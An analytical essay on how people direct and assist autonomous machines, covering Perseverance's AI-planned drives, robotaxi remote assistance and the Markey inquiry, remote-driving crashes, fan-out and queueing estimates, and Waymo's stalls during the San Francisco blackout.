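Sometimes people have to loosen a limit rather than add one. In late 2024 the rover crossed ground so featureless that it couldn't measure its progress by comparing pictures, and on two drives its protective software stopped it. For the next drive the planners made an exception that the rover could not have made for itself. They switched off the standard protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew the rover was built to free itself even after turning its wheels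 for 20 metres without moving forward.

### Moving the mapmakers' work

Until recently, Perseverance also needed people to determine its exact position. It estimates its position from pictures taken as it drives, but small errors add up, and after a long drive the estimate can be wrong by as much as 35 metres. The rover might then stop early because the estimate places it too close to a hazard. Mapping experts on Earth would compare a panorama from the rover with pictures from orbit and send back the correct position. This exchange could take a day or more.

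In February 2026 the rover began doing the matching itself. The process takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres. The engineers had tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time.

JPL's description of this as working "without human help" is true of the matching, but people still provide the map. In December 2025, the team had sent the rover an orbital map of the area ahead to match its pictures against. People now do the mapping before a series of drives instead of after each one. This lets the rover keep going, but gives people fewer natural chances to look at where it has ended up and change their minds.

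### The drives that an AI model planned

AutoNav steers between waypoints, fixed points along a route that planners usually space no more than 100 metres apart. People had always chosen the waypoints, but on 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove two routes whose waypoints came from Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic.

According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed high-resolution pictures from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

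Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to the model. The model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side, the drivers used ground-level pictures, which the model had not seen, to divide the route more precisely.

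JPL wrote in its subtitle that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That may reasonably describe the first draft, but if Anthropic is right that the drivers adjusted the plan, it doesn't describe the version that reached Mars. It also leaves out the years of human driving that the model worked from.

For the route, human direction mostly turned into review. The rover could not act on the model's plan until people sent it, so they were still in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. They had the same causal position as before, but they now corrected a path instead of drawing one. Larger choices, such as which region to explore and which rocks to sample, stayed with the mission team.

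The sand ripples are a small piece of evidence that the drivers' review was more than a formality, because the drivers improved the route using information the model did not have. The digital twin was a different kind of check. JPL says its purpose was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic says it also predicted hazards, but a simulation can only be as good as its information about the ground. The large number of variables is weak evidence about whether a person would have noticed a bad route.

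Baum and Laux distinguish between two people who have the same power to approve a decision, one who judges it independently and one who judges it through the machine's own representation of the problem. The drivers were closer to the first because they had ground-level pictures. A future model will presumably get those pictures too, and then any advantage the drivers have will have to come from experience. Anthropic lists shorter operator training as one of the new method's benefits. But if operators learned to recognise a bad route by planning hundreds of their own, less practice could eventually make them worse reviewers.

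The engineers estimate that the model will halve the time it takes to plan a route. That's plausible, but the estimate comes from two drives, and the company reporting it sells the model. A better test would have people and the model plan the same routes separately, and would count the time spent on checking as well as drafting. Some patience is justified because a rover can get stuck permanently, as Spirit did when it drove into a sand trap in 2009.

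### Changing the plan during an underwater mission

Ocean surveys are an example of human direction moving the other way, from before the mission to during it. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so early autonomous underwater vehicles were largely on their own after launch. If the first hour of a two-day survey showed that the interesting chemistry was elsewhere, the scientists might not find out until they recovered the vehicle.

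The Woods Hole engineers Mindell describes changed this by giving their autonomous vehicles acoustic links to the ship. Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so an instruction reaches a vehicle three kilometres down in about two seconds. The link carries far less data than a cable would, too little to steer by live video. But a few readings and a position can be enough for a scientist to abandon the rest of a survey and send the vehicle to a more promising area. This is direction, even though the vehicle is already in the water, because it gives the vehicle a new task.

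With the link, the first plan no longer has to anticipate everything. Scientists can start with a broad survey and choose the details once they have some results, without bringing the vehicle back to the surface. The Mars team works in much the same way from day to day.

People who can redirect a vehicle may not know when to do so. The people watching James Kinsey's plume-tracing vehicle knew where it was going but not why. The vehicle would have been easier to direct if it had also reported its current aim, even in a few words.

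### Labels and demonstrations

People give machines that learn much of their direction through examples. Someone labelling pictures for a driverless car might draw an outline around every pedestrian. During training, the software adjusts itself until its outlines match the labeller's closely enough, and it then applies what it has learned to streets the labeller never saw. What it learns includes the labeller's small decisions, such as whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and whether to outline a person half hidden behind a van. If labellers make these decisions badly in thousands of pictures, the car may behave badly too, when none of them is present.

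Demonstration works similarly for movement. A person guides a robot arm through folding a towel, perhaps hundreds of times, while the system records the camera images and the motions together. The software learns to produce a suitable motion when the camera captures a similar image. It can also pick up the person's habits, including bad ones, and it may fail to handle a towel that has fallen on the floor if nobody demonstrated that. The person guiding the arm is preparing it for later work, not secretly doing that work for a customer who believes the robot is operating alone.

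Labels and demonstrations count as direction when people can correct them after seeing how the machine behaves, and then retrain it. Labels and demonstrations are part of the design if the product's maker will never update it. Either way, a labeller may be in the loop during training but has no part in the finished system's decisions.

The people who provide examples work on very different terms. Companies often buy labelling from contractors, many of them in countries with lower wages, and a contractor may not know which product the labels are for. By contrast, the rover drivers whose experience helped Claude plan its routes are highly trained engineers with a say in how the mission runs, but even their jobs were not secure. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, equal to 53.2% of its size. Five lost their jobs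 in layoffs at JPL, four more lost theirs in budget cuts, and another four left because of a change in the remote work policy. The project replaced only 40% of those who left. None of this was because of the AI model, which planned its first drive in the last month of that period.

An organisation that directs a system by example can keep using what its staff recorded, or the labels a contractor made, after those people have left. When conditions change, as the terrain did for Perseverance at the crater rim, the organisation needs someone who can tell that the old examples no longer fit.

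## Decisions during operation: remote assistance and remote driving

Even a well-prepared driverless car will meet situations on the road that nobody planned for. When its software cannot determine what to do, a remote assistant usually advises it. At least one robotaxi company, Tesla, also allows remote driving. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 and published their replies. One reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), came from a developer of driverless trucks.

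### How a car gets help

At Waymo, the car's software starts the exchange with remote staff, whom the company calls agents and who do not monitor the cars for trouble. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that encounters an unusual pattern of traffic cones at a construction site and sends a question about which lane they close. Waymo told Markey that, as an extra precaution, a car may also send a request when it could confidently proceed without help.

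At some companies, the car sends a proposal along with its request. A car from Motional, a robotaxi developer, comes to a safe stop and sends a plan for the agent to approve or replace. Motional told Markey that it doesn't use remote assistance operators, but it described people who do much the same job, which it calls remote vehicle assistance. At May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities, agents approve manoeuvres that would take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".

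Waymo's system assigns each request to an available agent whom the company has certified for that kind of question. The agent sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what its sensors have detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see important events from before the request, such as a police officer waving traffic away. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the staff also get sound from the vehicle and can see what it is about to do.

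The agent may answer yes or no, or tell the car that a certain lane is closed. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it. Waymo describes a narrow, blocked street where an agent guided a car onto a private driveway, which its cars don't normally use, to let a truck through. A Motional agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. At Waymo the exchange takes seconds on average, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

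The car does not have to follow a remote agent's answer. Its software compares a suggested path with what the sensors detect at that moment, and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check should work well for paths, since the sensors can detect obstacles, but it is likely to work less well for factual answers. If the software could not tell which lane the cones closed, it has little basis for rejecting an agent's wrong answer.

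If nobody answers a vehicle's request for remote help, what happens next depends on the company and the question. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. An Aurora truck that gets no reply makes a safe stop, for example by pulling off the freeway. A Motional car that loses its connection stops or stays where it is, and the company may send someone out to it. But Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that a car unsure about crossing at a traffic light without power stays put until an agent answers, which left some cars standing at intersections during a San Francisco blackout.

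Sometimes remote advice is not enough, and a member of Waymo's roadside staff has to drive the car away, which can take too long. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer got into the car and moved it.

### The Markey inquiry

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on seven companies' replies to fourteen questions. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driving licence. Connection delays varied between companies, and each company seemed to set its own limit. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts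 this because of an incident in Austin involving a school bus.

Without intervention rates, outsiders cannot estimate how long a fleet could operate without its remote staff. Waymo called the rate a trade secret. It also argued that people can learn little about its cars from a count of requests, since the software resolves most requests by itself. Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's driving plan, which would address this objection, but Waymo did not give that number either. May Mobility objected that companies measure these things differently, so the numbers would be misleading. This concern is fair, but a common definition would resolve it.

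Motional came closest to answering. It reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. The company cites the drop as evidence of better software, and it may be. But the percentages don't show how many interactions there were, so a car in 2026 could have needed help once a day or once a mile.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. That's fair, but a low intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean the cars are safe, because a company can lower the rate by programming its cars to request help in fewer situations. A regulator would also need to see the mistakes cars make when they don't request help and when they receive a wrong answer.

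### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for these signals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without crashing.

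Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Three passed after the Waymo car had stopped but before it sent its question, a fourth passed before the agent answered, and the fifth followed the Waymo car. So the remote agent's mistake led the Waymo car to do what drivers with a direct view of the bus also did. But the Waymo car had stopped before any of them passed, and staying there would have been safer.

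Markey's office asks about two possible explanations that don't fit well: that the agent had no US driving licence, and that a slow connection supplied outdated information. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so there was no overseas connection, and Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The bus was also still showing its signals when the car set off, so even a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them. The agent may have misread the picture or the question, or answered too quickly. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, but there is no evidence that this played a part.

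The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing Reuters, says the agency was still investigating in November.

### Testing "advice, not control"

*Advice, not control* (2026) defends Waymo's remote assistance arrangements. The title accurately describes who steers, since the agent in Novi had no steering wheel or pedals and the software did all the driving.

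Whether the agent was in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, is a separate question. The agent was in the loop if the car had to wait for an answer before passing the bus, as cars have done at dark traffic lights. In that case, the "No" worked as permission to go. If the software could have decided on its own, the agent was on the loop, and the answer changed the outcome only if the car would otherwise have kept waiting.

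A month before the Austin incident, Waymo had recalled its cars because they would sometimes stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its signals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault. Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident. The agent's answer is the obvious explanation for why the car moved, but an imperfect repair could have contributed.

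NHTSA is now examining that repair. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the update. NHTSA will look for the causes of these incidents, which may include more wrong answers from agents. Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March.

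Whichever explanation is right, the car did not reject the agent's answer. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". A car can reject a false answer only if it has other evidence of what is true, and the Waymo car sent its question because its reading of the signals was uncertain. The companies' assurance is believable for collisions that the sensors can predict, such as driving into a wall, but much less so for the meaning of a sign, a signal or a gesture.

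The word "advice" therefore understates how much influence the agent can have. May Mobility describes the role more candidly, because an agent who approves a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's normal limits is giving permission.

### Whether remote assistants are drivers

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense". He accepts that they don't operate the cars by remote control, but says driving involves more than steering and braking. In his view, someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, which he says happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

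At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo described the agent's information as "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to the computer in a modern car, yet the person pressing it is a driver. The comparison shows that someone who supplies only one input can still be a driver, but not that an agent is one, because a person pressing the pedal is also watching the road and can react to whatever happens next. Waymo says its cars' requests to agents are not designed to help the cars avoid collisions in real time.

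Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds while it is getting help, and as Level 4 again afterwards. This seems a poor fit, because a Level 2 driver watches the road throughout, whereas an agent answers one question and cannot brake. SAE International's category of remote assistance describes the agent's job better.

Andrew Miller defends Waymo's view in his newsletter, Changing Lanes. He argues that when traffic cones are confusingly placed, the car gets information from a source it treats as trustworthy, but the driving system is still responsible for what it does with that information. Koopman answers this sort of claim by arguing that a car is not a legal person and so cannot be responsible for anything.

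Koopman challenged Waymo to state in writing that its remote assistants are not drivers. Less than two weeks later, Waymo wrote to Markey that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". This is close to the statement Koopman asked for, but it leaves open whether the agents drive the vehicle indirectly, which is roughly what he thinks they do.

Much of this disagreement is about which part of driving matters. Waymo's account better describes how fast an agent has to react, since the car can brake for a child without waiting for anyone. But Koopman's better describes what an agent needs to know, because a person who decides whether a school bus is showing its signals needs to recognise them as reliably as a driver would, whatever the job is called. Koopman thinks the important question is whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough.

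### Remote driving and its collisions

In remote driving, a person is clearly driving the car. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators may take direct control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. The company calls this a last resort. Operators have milder options to try first, such as nudging the car a short distance forward or backward, rebooting its systems or changing its destination. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that operators can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it. The Waymo car in front of the ambulance shows why that could be valuable.

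Waymo has a similar tool for one rare situation, when a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo doesn't regard this as remote driving, and as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training. The tool gives the agent far less freedom than a Tesla operator has, but its use is hard to describe as advice, because the agent decides that the car will move and roughly where.

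Federal crash reports describe several collisions in which a remote Tesla operator was driving. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor, an employee in the car, asked for help. Electrek (2026) reports that the remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. The crash injured one person, who was not hospitalized. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. The public learned how these crashes happened only in May 2026, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep the descriptions confidential.

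Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a third collision, in Houston. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential street, and the remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph.

By November 2026, Tesla had reported five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator had taken over the car. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's study of the federal data, counts them among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla reported all five to NHTSA with its automated system "verified engaged". In two of them, it did not mark a remote operator in the field for who was driving, so a search of that field alone would miss them.

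These crashes aren't enough to establish how dangerous remote driving is, because Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators do it. Operators also take over when a car is already in an awkward spot, where any driver would be more likely to hit something. The crashes do show that the 10 mph cap limits the damage without preventing collisions. Tesla's other safeguards include checking the connection and the condition of the car, but neither check would keep an operator from steering into a fence.

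Motorhead also notes that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote person driving. This is expected, since both companies say they don't use remote driving. The reports don't establish that remote staff do no harm, because a count of crashes leaves out mistakes that don't cause a collision, such as the agent's wrong answer in Austin that sent a car past a bus that was loading children.

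### Rules for remote staff

No federal standard governed remote assistance when Senator Markey's office finished its inquiry in the spring of 2026. The office promised a bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry. Republican congressman Buddy Carter has also raised concerns, asking the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's agents in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

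Federal regulators have some indirect influence. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, which can question a recall, as it is doing over the school buses. NHTSA can also attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from the usual rules. Zoox's exemption expressly permits remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting.

The industry has also written its own guidance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, part of SAE's industry arm, published a voluntary best practice for remote assistance in 2023, which Aurora says it conforms to. Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against the same document in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites and also checked whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo says it passed the audit.

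California has binding rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, sets training requirements, which Zoox told Markey it meets. Nuro, which develops self-driving systems for other manufacturers, told him that the department reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the necessary permits. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, requires companies to report every stop of two minutes or more when a car cannot proceed without outside help.

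That report is the closest thing to an intervention rate that a regulator collects, but it leaves out requests that an agent answers promptly. The agent in Austin could have answered within seconds, and the exchange would not have counted as a stoppage. Waymo also treats its quarterly figures as confidential. It argues that, without expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain the car needed the help it received.

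## How many machines one person can look after

A remote assistant who answers one car's question in half a minute can then help another car, so a few dozen people may be enough for thousands of cars. The number each person can support depends on how often the cars need help, how long the help takes, and whether they need it at the same time.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can manage "fan-out". Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, work it out from two averages. One is neglect time, or how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. The other is interaction time, which is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to its best. The formula is:

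machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs by itself for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help from a person. While it runs, that person has time to help 19 other robots, so she can look after 19/1 + 1 = 20 in all.

That is an upper limit. The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent, that each one needs help just as the person finishes with the one before, and that she never gets a break. As in the removal test, the result also depends on how much poor performance a company will tolerate.

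Later research has mostly lowered the estimates. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used a simulation in which one operator supervised four military drones. A machine may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs her, so they add this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. In the example above, an average wait of one minute would cut the number of robots from 20 to about 10.

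When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed attention. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. This should be less of a problem with a robotaxi that requests help automatically, although someone still has to notice when it makes a mistake without sending a request. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed much worse. Keeping the person in the example below that level would limit her to 14 robots.

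People can also misjudge how long a robot will manage alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can run unaided from the time its operator thinks it can. The more these times differ, the fewer robots the operator manages relative to the theoretical limit. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one person could manage.

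Researchers still use the formula as a rough guide. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a control table for drone fleets, estimated from pilot tests that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Manual control took about 38 seconds each time, including five to understand the situation. The study used the formula to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, then tested how pilots coped.

### Baemin's robots in Seoul

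Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, reports that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots in Seoul's Gangnam district, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. If each intervention takes as long as before, one person should be able to cover about eight times as many robots, or 16 to 24, which fits the company's claim.

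But better robots may be only part of the explanation. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, whereas the system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Constant watching takes all of a person's attention, however well the robots perform. The area's whole fleet is also only "more than 20" robots, so the claim may mean only that one person is enough for all of them, and we can't tell from it whether one person could manage 40.

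The robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The newspaper's headline is wrong, because this figure is not the share of journeys completed without help. If a typical delivery is two kilometres long, the remaining 0.8% is 16 metres, about the width of a large road. The figure would be 99.2% whether people helped the robot across one such road on every delivery, or drove one delivery in 125 from start to finish and never touched the other 124.

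A share of distance also leaves out waiting time, because a robot that stands at a kerb for ten minutes until someone answers covers no distance. To estimate how many operators Baemin needs, we would need to know how many interventions there are per hour and how long each one takes.

### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, once disclosed the kind of figures that all seven companies refused to give Senator Markey. Gizmodo quotes Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as saying that people assisted the cars 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. The company added that a car typically had a remote assistance session every four to five miles. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

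These figures are consistent. If a car needs a person 2–4% of the time, the formula allows 25 to 50 cars per person. With 15 to 20 cars each, Cruise's assistants would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time, which left some room for simultaneous requests. Vogt thought the rate was already low enough that reducing it much further would not save much money.

The *New York Times* reported a very different figure, 1.5 workers per vehicle, as quoted by Nexa (2023), an Italian research centre's website. The newspaper counted a much larger operations staff than the remote assistants on duty. The same fleet therefore had as many as 20 cars per person or 1.5 people per car, depending on who counted as support. Cruise had only about 400 cars and had stopped its driverless operations by then, so neither figure is a guide to how often today's robotaxis need help.

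### What 70 agents can tell us about Waymo

Waymo publishes its staffing but not its intervention rate. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The ratio of cars in service to agents must have been somewhat lower, since some cars are always charging or being cleaned. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes at least 294 people working 40 hours a week, or about ten cars per employee.

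The fleet drove over four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty for 168 hours provide 11,760 agent-hours, so the cars drove about 340 miles for each agent-hour. If a request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, each agent would answer 60 requests an hour, or one for about every 5.7 miles of driving. Waymo has not published either of those two assumed numbers, and the result changes a great deal with them:

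| Seconds per request | Share of time agents are busy | Miles driven per answered request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.9 |
| 30 | 100% | 2.8 |
| 30 | 50% | 5.7 |
| 30 | 10% | 28 |
| 120 | 10% | 113 |

Staffing therefore sets only an upper limit on the rate. If requests take 30 seconds, agents can answer at most one every 2.8 miles on average, but they could be answering far fewer. The limit also excludes requests that the cars resolve by themselves, so the figure of 70 agents doesn't prove that the cars hardly ever need help or that they need it all the time.

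The February ratio is already out of date. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 43 cars per agent, the larger fleet would need about 470 agents on duty. If Waymo uses fewer, the reason could be that the cars request help less often or that the agents are busier, and staffing figures alone would not show which.

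### Why requests form queues

All of these calculations use averages, but even unrelated requests sometimes arrive close together. Take the 20 robots that each run for about 19 minutes and then need about a minute of help. If the formula's assumption held, only one robot would be stopped at any moment. If both times vary at random, a standard queueing model gives a worse result.[^q]

On average, about three and a half of the 20 robots are stopped, and each waits about three minutes before the person gets to it, even though she is idle 13% of the time.

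Waits grow sharply as people get busier. Suppose one person handles requests from a large fleet, and each request takes 30 seconds on average. In the same kind of model, the average wait is 30 seconds × *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of time the person is busy. The wait is 30 seconds when that share is 50%, four and a half minutes at 90%, and nine and a half minutes at 95%. Long waits are still possible when the average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks, estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy at most 31% of the time, but cautions that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

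A company can shorten waits by having many agents share one queue, as Waymo does. If 70 agents were each busy 90% of the time, about three requests in ten would wait, and the average wait would be little more than a second. This is a big advantage of a large fleet, but it depends on the cars needing help for unrelated reasons.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study staffing when requests arrive in batches. In the system they consider, a car approaching a difficult spot simulates several possible futures and sends each one to a different person, so one car creates many jobs at once. They look for the number of staff that keeps the chance of exceeding capacity below a chosen target. The target can require immediate attention for at least part of a new batch or, more strictly, for all of it.

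When the batches are large, the backlog jumps as each one arrives and then drains away. Daw and colleagues find that batches strongly affect how well remote support performs. Even so, they conclude from 2018 data that it would need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. Each of their batches comes from a single car, though, and a citywide problem can produce a batch from hundreds of cars.

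### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages.

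They worked for the first few hours of this one too, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m., according to Waymo, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and agents took longer to answer. Cars stopped at intersections added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

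The agents were still at their desks, but a car at the back of the queue got little more help than it would have with no agents at all. The blackout was in effect an unplanned test of what happens when the agents are removed, and the service lasted less than an hour after the surge began.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Even after an agent answers a car's request, the car can't move if the one in front is still waiting, so the order in which agents answer matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. If he is right, hiring more agents would solve only part of the problem.

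The city's emergency services had trouble reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect such calls within 30 seconds. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests had slowed both its hotline and its answers to the cars.

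### Cars or stoppages?

Waymo initially refused to say how many vehicles had stalled. Its representative cited trade secrets at a state hearing on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company reported 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more to the state regulator.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, so the average was almost two stoppages per car, although some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all. Several accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA also writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

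The corrected figure is still only a rough measure of the disruption. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour. But the count leaves out every wait of less than two minutes, and it treats a two-minute stop the same as an hour's obstruction. Waymo's filing does not give the lengths of the stops, although the regulator had asked for them.

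In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved the car in 62 cases and first responders moved it in two. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63.

### When every car asks at once

A problem that affects many cars at once can quickly overwhelm a large staff. In a simple model, 70 agents who take 30 seconds over each request can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars are waiting, and each asks again soon after getting an answer because the next traffic light is dark too, each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes. A car with ten dark lights on its route would wait more than an hour in total.

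The actual load seems to have been lighter than that. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, and half of them had fallen within a single hour, the agents would have received about 58 such requests a minute. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per answer should have managed that, even if the rest of the fleet was already taking up half their time. So the answers may have taken much longer, or fewer agents may have been available. The cars may also have sent many other requests as the streets filled up, or the queue may have worked badly, as Smith suspected. The number of requests and agents that evening would help to show the cause, but Waymo's filing doesn't include either figure.

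In the model, doubling the number of agents to 140 helps, but each car still waits about three and a half minutes for every answer. Waymo told the supervisors that it can bring in more agents when demand rises and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added.

The more promising change now lets Waymo mark a region as having a blackout and send that information to the whole fleet. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said that cars which then meet dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. In terms of the four roles, one act of direction replaces hundreds of separate decisions on the same question. But a mistake in the message would reach every car in the region, whereas an agent's wrong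 answer affects only one.

A ratio of 43 cars per agent describes an ordinary day, when one car needs help with traffic cones and another with a delivery van. It does not account for a flood, a software fault or a failed phone network, any of which could give hundreds of cars the same problem at once. To judge whether a company has enough staff, a regulator would need to know how many cars a single event could stop and how long the agents would take to get them moving again. Waymo's message to the fleet deals with dark traffic lights, but cars with a shared problem that nobody has prepared a message for would still join the same queue for an agent.

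## Maintaining the machine and speaking for it

Robotaxi passengers sometimes leave a door open. A remote agent can tell the car which lane is closed but cannot shut the door. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that operators pay gig workers nearby to do it. A taxi driver would have closed the door without thinking, and would also have woken a sleeping passenger and told a police officer why she had stopped.

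A company that automates her job can easily overlook this work because it accompanies driving but isn't part of it. She also did it without being asked, so nobody had a reason to record how often it came up.

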